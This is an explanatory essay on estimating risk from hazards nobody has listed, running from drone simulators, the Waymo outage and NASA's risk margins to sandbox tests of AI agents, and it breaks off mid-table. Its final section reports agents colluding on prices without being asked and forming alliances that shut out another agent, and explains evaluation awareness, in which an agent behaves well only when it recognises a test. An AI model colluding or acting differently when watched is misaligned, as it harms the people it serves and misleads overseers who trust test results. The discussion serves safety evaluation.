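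Staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, used STPA to find real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. A new team with a different method will often find something the previous one missed, as the warfarin study shows, so the NRC's result is better evidence for adding STPA to other methods than for relying on it alone. Many organisations still use only one method. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, of which 49 used a single technique and 12 used two.

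### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is the international standard for the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF) of road vehicles. It deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, the camera in an automatic braking system might work as designed but be unable to make out a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard sorts the scenarios a vehicle might encounter into four areas, illustrated here with the drone.

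| Area | Scenarios | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A light breeze on a warm day |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A strong gust late in a long flight |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A flight past the mast, before anyone suspects it |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A flight through warm air from a bakery chimney, which nobody has considered and which does no harm |

The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. For area 2, engineers improve the design or restrict where the vehicle operates, then retest the known scenarios. Area 3 requires exploration, which can include hazard analysis, randomised simulation, long drives on public roads and monitoring after release. A hazardous scenario moves from area 3 to area 2 when somebody discovers it, and to area 1 when engineers have made the vehicle safe in it. The mast, for example, remains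 a hazard after it is discovered until the company changes a route or the drone.

These areas depend on what people know, so they do not correspond to what a simulator contains. The drone company could run random simulations for months and correctly report that area 3 had shrunk, even though the part involving radio signals was as large as before. Nobody can measure area 3 directly, so if a search stops turning up new scenarios, the team may have found nearly all the hazards or only those its method can find.

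### Testing an effect without knowing its cause

An engineer at the drone company might object that most of this searching is unnecessary. A bird strike, ice or a cracked propeller can each bring down a drone by reducing its thrust. A simulator that cuts thrust at random covers all three, along with causes of lost thrust that nobody has thought of. Feeding the flight computer random false headings would cover the mast in the same way.

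This is *fault injection*, and the objection is largely right. The simulator still can't reveal whether the town has a mast, but the company may not need to know if the drone can survive any heading error that a mast could cause. Nearly everything that disturbs a drone's flight acts on its motors, sensors, power supply, computer or radio link, or pushes on its body. Engineers can list those far more easily than everything in a town. Adding random thrust loss puts a new process in the simulator's ontology. The ontology still has no birds, but the danger that one will stop a propeller is now execution risk.

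*Randomised dynamics* applies the same idea to how the drone moves. The simulator draws new values for weight, drag, motor strength and sensor delay for each flight, rather than using one assumed set. Robotics researchers train controllers this way, hoping the real machine will behave like one more variation. A simulated drone with weak motors and extra drag could represent one with worn propellers and a badly taped parcel, though nobody programmed either fault.

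Neither technique shows how often an effect will occur. Suppose the simulated drone crashes in 2% of flights with an injected loss of thrust. If real drones lose thrust once in 10,000 flights, that means one crash in 500,000 flights, but if they lose it once in 100, it means one in 5,000. The company needs real flights or incident records to estimate how often drones lose thrust.

Both techniques also fail when the real effect lies outside what the engineers chose to inject. The ranges may be too narrow. If the ranges for ten randomised settings each have an independent 95% chance of including the true value, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten do. The effect may also take a form that the test cannot produce. A half-full tub of soup shifts its weight as the drone turns, and no fixed parcel weight reproduces that.

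Ice is a poor example for the objection because it can weaken all the propellers at once, add weight and make the motors draw more power, which drains the battery sooner. A test that cuts the thrust of one motor at a time may cover a bird strike reasonably well, but it doesn't cover these combined effects.

A drone can cause harm even when nothing disturbs it. Suppose it flies perfectly over a riding school and startles a horse, which throws its rider. Injecting faults into the drone would not have revealed this danger, and the simulator would record a successful delivery. Somebody also has to think about how the drone affects the town.

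### When a whole fleet fails together

Testing one drone at a time can also hide problems that appear when many drones have the same trouble at once. Suppose the company has 100 drones in the air and three operators, who each take a minute to answer a drone's request for help. In a test with one drone, the answer arrives after a minute. If something makes all 100 drones request help at once, the last drone gets its answer after more than half an hour. If every drone has ten minutes of battery left, the operators can help 30, and the other 70 have to land wherever they are.

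A similar problem occurred in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut affecting up to 130,000 customers put out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation before proceeding. On the day of a large power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But so many lights were out that requests spiked and a backlog formed, and in some cases the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut. The company eventually paused the service, told its cars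 to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. A smaller cut would not have exposed the problem if the requests stayed within the system's capacity. A test with one car and one dark signal would probably have gone well too, given how many signals the cars crossed successfully. In its account, Waymo does not describe its simulations. They may have left out a power cut on this scale, or included one without the queue for confirmation, or they may have revealed the problem and people underestimated it.

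Engineers can look for this kind of failure by injecting the same fault into every vehicle at once, but the simulation also has to include whatever the vehicles share. Waymo's cars share the confirmation system and the road space. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, some of the stranded taxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That may be hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

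Waymo is responding by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it could also give the fleet another shared weakness, because a mistake in that information might affect every car at once. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that driverless cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads and cut phone networks as well as putting out traffic lights, so a simulated power cut alone would not provide that proof.

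### Simulators that learn their contents

A *learned world model* is a neural network that generates a simulated environment from patterns in recorded data. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), data essentially determine how a machine-learning component behaves, whereas instructions do so for a classical algorithm.

Waymo (2026) announced a world model for testing its driving software. The model is adapted from Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which learned from a large and varied collection of videos. It generates camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can write prompts, change the road layout and other traffic, or choose how the car drives. The examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant. Waymo says the model lets it explore situations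 that its fleet has never directly observed.

An engineer who types "elephant" has already thought of elephants, so a test can reveal an unlisted hazard only if the model adds something the engineer didn't request. Suppose the engineer asks for a street after a storm, and the model adds a loose cable hanging at windscreen height because something similar appeared in its training videos. If the simulated car drives into the cable, the test has revealed a hazard that nobody on the team had listed.

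The data-processing inequality still applies, with the training data and the engineers' instructions in place of a designer's description. All of the model's information about the world must come from those two sources. Video does not record magnetic fields, so a world model of the drone company's town would probably leave out the mast's effect unless the videos showed drones swerving near the mast. The model could also get the frequency of events wrong, since people are more likely to film a tornado than drizzle.

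A world model can also produce false details. Waymo describes using knowledge from two-dimensional video to generate three-dimensional lidar readings. If none of its cars has encountered an elephant, the company has no real lidar recording to compare with the generated one. The simulated elephant might also move unlike a real one. A crash in this test could therefore be a false alarm, and a car that passes the simulated elephant safely might not do the same with a real one.

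Simulators that only reconstruct a recorded drive produce visibly broken images when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because they have no observations to work from. Waymo says its world model fills these gaps while keeping the scene realistic and consistent, and presents this as an advantage. But broken images also show engineers that the simulation has gone beyond its data, and they lose that warning when the generated street looks convincing.

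The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Until such evidence exists, engineers would do better to treat a failure in the world model as a lead to check. For instance, they could hang a foam cable across a test track and see whether the real car stops.

They could also test the world model itself. One of Waymo's examples begins with a real encounter with a car going the wrong way and then switches to generated images. Engineers could hold back recordings of other real incidents from training, give the model the opening seconds of each, and compare many generated continuations with what happened. If the continuations never include anything like the real event, the model probably leaves out something important. The test should also include many uneventful drives, because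 otherwise a model that generated hazards on every drive would score well.

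## Estimating the risk that remains

However long the drone company searches, it can't be sure that it has found every hazard, so its estimate of the risk should allow for the possibility that its simulator is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to do this. They imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound, but its authors may have made a mistake. In terms of a model, their formula is

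P(harm) = P(harm | adequate) × P(adequate) + P(harm | inadequate) × P(inadequate),

where the vertical bar means "if the model is". A model is adequate if it predicts the relevant features precisely enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for most engineering, for example, but not for electrons in atoms.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. The correction matters most for very small probabilities. It might raise a risk of 10% to 10.001%, a negligible change. It also nearly always raises a tiny estimate, because the risk if the argument is flawed is almost always higher than one in a billion.

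An argument can fail because of an error in its calculations, its model or the theory behind the model. Verification can catch a wrong calculation, and comparison with reality can expose a poor model. A faulty theory is harder to detect because everyone in the field may share it. Ord and colleagues cite Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet.

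To show that flaws are common, the paper cites an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though patients' lives may depend on it. Most of this evidence comes from medicine, so it is only a rough guide to physics or drone simulators. The paper itself probably makes an error in attributing Castle Bravo's unexpected yield to lithium-7, an explanation that Bates and Chadwick later rejected.

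### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply their formula to particle colliders. One fear was that a collider might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. A study that was a key part of the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States put this risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

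The study needed about 30 steps to reach that figure. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The possibility of an error would add more risk than the study's own estimate unless the chance of disaster given an error was below about 1 in 1.5 million.

Part of the evidence came from cosmic rays, natural particles that have been striking the Moon and stars throughout their history, often with more energy than any collider can produce. These collisions are a little like the drone company's real flights, because they include whatever physics the theorists have left out. But in 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that if such collisions did destroy planets, only people on surviving planets would be around to consider the evidence, so the Earth's survival proves less than it seems to.

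RHIC had been running for five years by then. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues cite this episode to show that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument. It also shows that correcting a flaw doesn't always raise the estimated risk, since the corrected limit was lower than the original.

The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was black holes. Physicists Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments that it was safe. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If those theories are wrong, any black holes that cosmic rays create should keep their electric charge. The charge would make them interact with matter and stop inside the Earth, where they have evidently done no harm. If that is wrong too, black holes capable of consuming the Earth quickly would already have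 destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the others fail.

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. If the argument behind such a number has even a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, the overall risk depends almost entirely on how large the risk would be if it were flawed.

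Ord and colleagues therefore work backwards from an acceptable risk. If people would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, and there are 6.5 billion people on Earth, the probability that it destroys the Earth must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They say that few people would claim to know this probability, and that setting it so low requires an argument.

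This calculation identifies the assumption that needs support, which the original safety report did not discuss. It isn't evidence that the LHC was dangerous, because the true number could be far below 0.15%.

Independent arguments are less likely to all fail at once. If the drone company bought a second simulator, and each had an independent 5% chance of being inadequate, the chance that both were inadequate would be 0.25%. But if both teams left out radio signals because neither had thought of them, the second simulator would not reduce the danger from the mast.

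### The drone company's figures

The company has flown 1,000,000 simulated deliveries and 3,000 real ones without a crash. A record of no crashes limits how high the risk is likely to be, but doesn't mean that it is zero. If each flight has a probability *p* of crashing, the chance that *n* flights all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*.

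*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without a particular disaster. After 100 operations without one, the risk could still be as high as 3%. For the drone, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 crashes per million flights based on the simulation and 1 per 1,000 based on the real flights.

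Suppose the company thinks there is a 5% chance that its simulator is inadequate. It can use the simulated limit for the adequate case and the real one for the inadequate case:

(0.000003 × 0.95) + (0.001 × 0.05) = 0.00005285

This is about 5.3 crashes per 100,000 flights, or one in 19,000. Nearly 95% of the total comes from the possibility that the simulator is inadequate.

| What the company does | Estimated crashes per million flights |
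|---|---|
| Nothing more | 52.9 |
| Runs 100 times as many simulated flights, without a crash | 50.0 |
| Halves the chance that the simulator is inadequate | 27.9 |
| Makes ten times as many real flights, without a crash | 7.9 |

Running a hundred times more simulation lowers the estimated risk by only about 5%. Finding out whether the simulator is adequate changes the estimate much more, even though the simulated flights stay the same.

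These calculations treat upper limits as if they were probabilities, which is useful for illustration but exaggerates the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining results from the rule of three makes the overall estimate even more pessimistic. A less cautious estimate of about 1/*n* for each crash rate would reduce every figure in the table to roughly a third, without changing how the options compare.

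The rule also assumes that the flights are independent trials of the same activity. If the 3,000 real flights took place on just 100 days, and the main danger is a type of weather that lasts all day, the company has something closer to 100 independent trials. The limit would then be about 3 bad days in every 100, no matter how many drones flew each day.

The 5% must also be the company's opinion after seeing the real flights. If the company held that opinion beforehand, the flights should have lowered it, just as clean flights past the mast would lower an engineer's estimate of interference. For a flaw that causes one crash in 1,000 flights, the 5% would fall to about a quarter of 1%. For a flaw that causes one crash in 10,000, it would fall only to about 3.8%, because such a flaw has a 74% chance of causing no crash in 3,000 flights. Either flaw would then add about 3 or 4 crashes per million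 flights to the estimate, not 50. The company could still defend 5% if it has other reasons to doubt the simulator, such as a large model discrepancy on one street, or if it expects future flights to be different.

### How often something new turns up

The company can also use the 200 anomaly reports from the real flights to estimate the chance that the next report will describe a new kind of anomaly. Suppose its engineers sort the reports into kinds, and 14 of the kinds appear only once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which comes from the wartime codebreaking work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, divides the number of kinds seen once by the total number of reports. Here it is 14/200, or about 7%.

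This works because a report picked at random from the 200 has a 7% chance of being one of the 14 whose kind appears only once. Someone who had read only the other 199 would not have seen that kind before. The next report to arrive should have about the same chance of being of a new kind.

The company receives one report for every 15 flights, so it can expect a new kind of anomaly about once in every 214 flights. This estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the new anomalies will be. Most may be harmless jolts, but one could be the compass problem. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort the reports. If they count jolts in different streets as separate kinds, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise.

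Good–Turing doesn't help find hazards outside the simulator. Suppose the million simulated flights produce 60,000 anomalies, and only six kinds appear once. The estimated chance that the next simulated anomaly will be of a new kind is then 1 in 10,000. That may be correct, but it means only that the company has seen nearly everything the simulator is likely to produce. The simulator can't produce wrong headings caused by the mast, so they don't affect the estimate.

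Reports from real flights become unreliable for this estimate when conditions change. If all 3,000 flights took place between April and September, the 7% applies to further flights in those months, but the first icy morning or a move to a second town could produce several new kinds of anomaly at once. The estimate can also fall when the risk hasn't, for example if staff tire of filling in forms and report only the familiar problems.

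### NASA's margins for unknown risks

The drone company's 5% is only an assumption, but organisations with longer histories can check how far their past estimates differed from what happened. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, does this mainly for spacecraft. It proposes that engineers add a margin to the results of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), as they already do for a project's cost or a spacecraft's mass. The margin covers hazards that nobody has thought of and hazards that people know about but underestimate.

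A study examined 19 rocket families that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Among families with at least five launches, 28% of the first five launches failed. The long-term failure rate was about 7%, a quarter of that. Few of these programmes had a probabilistic risk assessment, so the comparison shows how much rockets improve with experience, not how wrong a particular prediction was.

Nuclear power provides a more direct test. The Reactor Safety Study, the first full modern PRA, predicted one accident with a melted core in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 years and had three such accidents, counting Fukushima as one, or about four times the predicted rate. The study had left out poor control-room instruments, which were the main reason the Three Mile Island accident led to a melted core. But with only three accidents,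 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 12 times the prediction. The study was also about American reactors, not ones like Chernobyl's.

The Space Shuttle has the most detailed record, because NASA analysts later recalculated the risk of its early flights. They used a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) that reflected what engineers had learned from 30 years of operation, including the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Boyer (2018), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, compares the method to peeling an onion, because the analysts start with the final design and undo each change in turn.

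| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983 | About 1 in 35 |
| NASA's first in-house PRA of the Shuttle, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Full PRAs, 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Recalculated risk for the first flight in 1981 | 1 in 12 |

These estimates don't all describe the same design, because NASA kept changing the Shuttle. Even so, the gap between 1 in 12 and the figures from the early 1980s is large. According to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, before the accident managers believed the risk was only 1 in 100,000.

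The Shuttle had completed 24 flights before Challenger's last. If the risk of loss had been 1 in 12 on every flight, the chance of completing all 24 safely would have been about 12%, so those flights were weak evidence that the Shuttle was safe. By the rule of three, supporting the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 flights without a loss.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the Shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The risk fell in steps, mostly after accidents had made those causes obvious, and sometimes it rose. For instance, a change in how NASA applied foam to the external fuel tank unexpectedly increased debris strikes and raised the total risk by about 80%.

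Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the actual risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed PRA would have predicted at the time. However, they describe the causes of both Shuttle accidents as underappreciated rather than unknown. Engineers knew before Challenger that its rubber seals could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that loose foam could damage the orbiter. A model that included these hazards but set their probabilities too low would have had an error in execution risk. NASA's margins therefore cover both execution risk and ontology risk, and the Shuttle data can't separate them.

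From this history, the paper suggests how much extra risk to allow before a system's first flight, as a multiple of the known risk.

| Situation | Extra risk, as a multiple of known risk |
|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | 0 |
| Familiar technology, little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | About 1 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety ahead of cost and open management | About 2 |
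| New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety and a tendency towards hierarchical management | About 4 |
| Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, and a highly hierarchical organisation using new technology | Up to 9 |

Benjamin and colleagues consider a factor of 4 typical of complex systems with little or no operating experience. If NASA's limit for such a system is 1 in 100, the calculated risk must be below 1 in 500. They present these factors as guidelines that apply only if the known risk agrees with results from similar systems that have a long record and full PRAs.

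The drone company doesn't meet that condition, so multiplying its simulated crash rate would be misleading. With a factor of 4, the company would add 12 crashes per million flights to the simulator's limit of 3, for a total of 15. If it then ran 100 times as many simulated flights, the total would fall to 0.15. Its allowance for unknown hazards would shrink a hundredfold even though the company had learned nothing about them.

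The paper multiplies because fixing a known hazard often protects against unknown ones. After Columbia, for example, astronauts began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, which also helped them find damage from tiny meteoroids. Multiplying makes sense when the known risk falls because somebody has improved the spacecraft, but running more simulations doesn't improve the drone.

Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, use a weighted average instead:

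*p* = (1 − *f*) *p*₀ + *f p*ₑ

Here *p*₀ is the PRA's estimate for a mature rocket, *p*ₑ is the failure rate of new rockets, and *f* is the weight given to *p*ₑ. The formula has the same structure as the one for model adequacy, but *f* measures immaturity rather than the probability that an analysis is wrong. If the PRA estimates that a mature rocket fails once in 100 launches, new rockets fail once in 10, and *f* is one half, the estimated failure rate is 5.5%.

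They find 15 failures in 151 first and second launches of new or substantially modified rockets by experienced developers. Their method can then give credit for familiar parts. In their example, an upper-stage engine that has already flown on other rockets gets an *f* of 0.12, while a new nose cone gets the full value of 1. They caution that new technology may also fail in ways that don't appear in the historical record.

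Even a good allowance for unknown risks can disappear in the presentation of the results. Boyer advises against showing risks in a pie chart, because the slices always add up to 100% and imply that the list of risks is complete.

### Can a probability cover something nobody has thought of?

Economists have studied a similar problem in their standard model of knowledge. The modeller lists every possible state of the world, and a person knows something if it is true in every state she considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) that such a model cannot represent a person who hasn't thought of something.

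Their argument can be adapted to an engineer who has never thought of the mast. She can't know that she is unaware of it, because knowing that would require thinking of it. So the statement "she doesn't know that she is unaware of the mast" is true in every state. Standard models assume that people know anything that is true in every state, so they imply that she knows this statement. But she has never thought about her own unawareness of the mast either, so she can't know the statement. Because of this contradiction, standard models can't include her.

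The result depends on assumptions about unawareness that seem reasonable for the engineer. It shows that modellers can't represent her ignorance of the mast by adding the mast to her list with a low probability, since that would describe somebody who had thought of it. It doesn't rule out other uses of probability here.

In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), Karni and Vierø propose that a person who thinks of a new possibility should take some probability away from the old ones while keeping the ratios between them the same. Suppose the engineer thinks a wrong heading has a 50% chance of coming from a loose connector, 30% from a software fault and 20% from a damaged compass. She then learns about the mast and gives it 40%. The other three should fall to 30%, 18% and 12%.

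The theory doesn't explain why she should choose 40%. She may also learn something that changes the ratios. For example, if all the wrong headings happened on one street, a loose connector becomes much less plausible, since it would have caused trouble elsewhere too. The rule also applies after she has thought of the mast, but the drone company needs an allowance for hazards that nobody there has thought of.

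P(inadequate) avoids part of this difficulty because it is a probability about the simulator, not about the mast. A person can suspect that her list is incomplete without knowing what is missing. If the company had built 20 earlier simulators and later found that 3 lacked something important, 15% would be a reasonable starting point for the next one. The company could then adjust that figure for how well the new simulator matched real flights.

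The harm if the simulator is inadequate is harder to estimate, because the company would have to imagine the consequences of a mistake without knowing what it is. Its 3,000 real flights help if they resemble future flights, because any flaw could have affected them.

### The objection that it is all guesswork

A sceptic could say that a company with no record of earlier simulators has made up its 5%. This complaint is serious because the answer is sensitive to that number. The estimates below use the same limits on the crash rate as before.

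| Chance that the simulator is inadequate | Estimated crashes per million flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 13 |
| 5% | 53 |
| 20% | 202 |

Using historical data still involves some guesswork, because somebody has to decide which history is relevant. Benjamin and colleagues found a failure rate of 28% for early launches, while Cross and Vesely found a rate of 10%, partly because they left out inexperienced developers and launches before 1980. A company testing its first drone could find reasons to prefer either comparison.

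But the company can't avoid the problem by refusing to choose a number. If it reports only the simulator's 3 crashes per million, it assumes either that there is no chance the simulator is inadequate or that an inadequate simulator would still give the right crash rate. Both assumptions are harder to defend than 5%. Boyer says that NASA abandoned early risk assessments in the 1960s because the results seemed too high, and did not return to quantitative ones until after Challenger. In the meantime, managers still had a figure of 1 in 100,000 in mind.

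*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger decision with decisions about advanced AI, argues that people have to use rough and disputed probabilities when they can't avoid a choice. Doing nothing is also a choice with its own risks. If the drone company cancels its service, vans will probably carry the parcels instead, with a risk of road accidents.

A related worry is that an allowance for unknown mistakes could justify banning almost anything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't cause a disaster. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply doesn't apply to the drone, because a drone that loses its way can hurt people in obvious ways that a drone on the shelf can't.

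They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and a report's one-in-a-billion estimate should stand, and a 10% chance that the correct figure is one in a million. The combined estimate is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times what the report claimed.

The company can make its guess easier to examine by asking how high P(inadequate) would have to be to matter. With the limits used here, the possibility of an inadequate simulator contributes more than half of the estimated risk once P(inadequate) exceeds about 0.3%. It is therefore more useful for the engineers to ask whether they are at least 99.7% sure the simulator is adequate than to agree on whether P(inadequate) is 2% or 8%. They shouldn't be that sure if nine drones have turned the wrong way on the same street and nobody can explain why.

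## Judging sandbox tests of AI agents

An *AI agent* is a large language model (a program that has learned to produce text by training on a huge amount of it) connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching files or sending messages. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox before release. The agent in the sandbox can be the same program that people will later use, but most of its surroundings are simulations or stand-ins.

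Suppose the drone company wants an agent to answer customers' messages, move deliveries and pay refunds. A typical sandbox test would look like this.

| Part of the test | In the sandbox | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The language model and its instructions | Real | Little, if the company releases exactly the same version |
| Customers | Another language model plays them | A customer who sends a blurred photo of the wrong parcel |
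| The refund system | A stand-in that always reports success | Slow, failed or repeated payments |
| Other agents | Absent | Two agents changing the same booking |
| Consequences | None | A patient who misses a dose because the agent moved her delivery |

Nobody wrote the language model's behaviour line by line, so the test can reveal conduct that no engineer foresaw. For example, the agent might promise refunds and never pay them. But the test can't reveal a hazard that comes from the refund system, because the sandbox doesn't include one.

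*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports on tests of a working business's customer-service agents, in which 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes. Tools that only look things up could stay live, but tools that change something returned made-up responses in the correct format. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. They did not cover the behavior, response times, stored state or side effects of the real systems behind the tools.

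Those gaps can be expensive. Suppose the drone company's real refund system takes 40 seconds to answer 1% of requests, and the agent retries after 30. If the company pays 2,000 refunds a month, it will pay about 20 of them twice. The stand-in answers at once, so the test never triggers a second payment.

A sandbox test runs the real agent in simulated surroundings, but even what it shows about the agent applies only to the version tested. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that rewording an agent's instructions or adding a tool effectively means testing a different agent.

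### Missing surroundings and the safety factor

*External validity* is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. Reid and colleagues list simplifications that make testing feasible but weaken external validity. Testers may run one agent alone, give it fewer tools than it will have later, use game-like scenarios, stop after a short time, or give the agent tidier information than it will get in practice.

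Adding detail may not solve the problem. A more complex simulation can look more like a realistic system in general while being harder to match to any particular one. The drone company could simulate very lifelike customers who complain about different things than its real customers do.

To compensate, Reid and colleagues propose multiplying an agent's failure rate in simulation, *p*, by a safety factor, *n*, to estimate its failure rate in use. The factor is small for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and large for a model of something complex. If *p* is 2% and *n* is 3, the company would plan for failures in 6% of conversations.

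The principle is sensible, but somebody has to choose *n*. The best justification would be a record comparing the simulated and real failure rates of earlier releases. Suppose the company has released five agents, and the real rate was at most three times the simulated rate. If the sixth release is no different in kind from the others, there is still a 1 in 6 chance that its ratio will be the highest yet. The company would need 19 earlier releases to reduce that chance to 1 in 20. If a release adds a new tool, the earlier ratios may not apply to it.

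Multiplication also fails when the simulated failure rate is high or zero. A rate of 30% and a factor of 5 give 150%, which is impossible. Multiplying the odds instead gives about 68%. If a test produces no failures, the rate is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. The company can use the rule of three to replace the zero with an upper limit, which is 1% for 300 conversations without a failure, and then multiply that limit.

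But no factor can account for the double refunds, because the sandbox can't produce them. A more honest formula would be

real failure rate ≈ *n p* + *q*,

where *q* is the rate of failures that the sandbox cannot produce. The company has to estimate *q* by trying the agent with the real refund system, perhaps with small sums and a person approving each payment.

### When agents meet other agents

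It is easy to leave other agents out of a sandbox test, because each may have passed its own test. Reid and colleagues imagine a shop with one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the money tied up in unsold goods. The first orders more, the second delays the orders, and they keep working around each other, which ruins the shop's profits even though both agents meet their targets.

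*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that test for problems of this kind. In one, three agents sold identical goods at a cost of 10 per unit. In each of ten rounds, the agents could message one another and each named a price. The lowest price won the sale, so competition should have pushed prices down towards 10. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices rose steadily or stayed at 15 or more.

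None of the instructions mentioned collusion. With basic instructions, it appeared in one run out of five. When the instructions also told the agents to value long-term returns, it appeared in none of five. When they also gave each agent a patient, reward-seeking personality, it appeared in three of five. Five runs per group are too few to show that the personality made the difference. If it had no effect, the three collusive runs in the last two groups would all fall in the last group about once in 12 times by chance. The experiment does show that agents can collude without anyone asking them to, which a test with a single seller could not have shown.

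In another experiment, agents A, B and C shared one computer chip. Each had a ten-hour job in two stages, and there were only 20 hours of cheap time. An agent that finished a stage went to the back of the queue but could move one other agent to the front. In four of six trials, A did this after its first stage, and it always chose C. Some of its written reasoning described C as an ally. When the move was free, A and C tended to use up all the cheap time, leaving B unable to finish.

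Huang and colleagues treat this as a harmful monopoly, but their own figures cast doubt on whether it harmed the group. Two ten-hour jobs fill the 20 cheap hours, so at least one agent had to miss out. If the agents had taken turns, all three would have finished the first stage, but none could have afforded the second, because it cost $600 at the expensive rate and each agent had $500. The alliance therefore raised the number of finished jobs from none to two. The alliance was unfair to B, but the result is better evidence that agents form alliances unprompted than that their alliances make the group worse off.

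Both experiments were themselves simulations, without real buyers or a competition regulator. They give the drone company a reason to test its agents together, but the company can't use them to predict how often agents will collude in a real market.

### Evaluation awareness

A sandbox can also mislead testers if the agent recognises that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and behaves differently as a result. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of the cases it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. If it recognises 99% of the test cases, testers will see misbehaviour in 1 case in 10,000. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in about 1 real conversation in 105. The test therefore understates the rate by a factor of 95. More test runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

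OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has measured how recognisable its tests are. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used three measures to compare real ChatGPT conversations with a range of standard tests, all using the model GPT-5.2. The tests included coding tasks, mathematics questions and a set of scenarios that Schoen and colleagues published in 2025 to look for *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own.

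| Measure | Real conversations | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|
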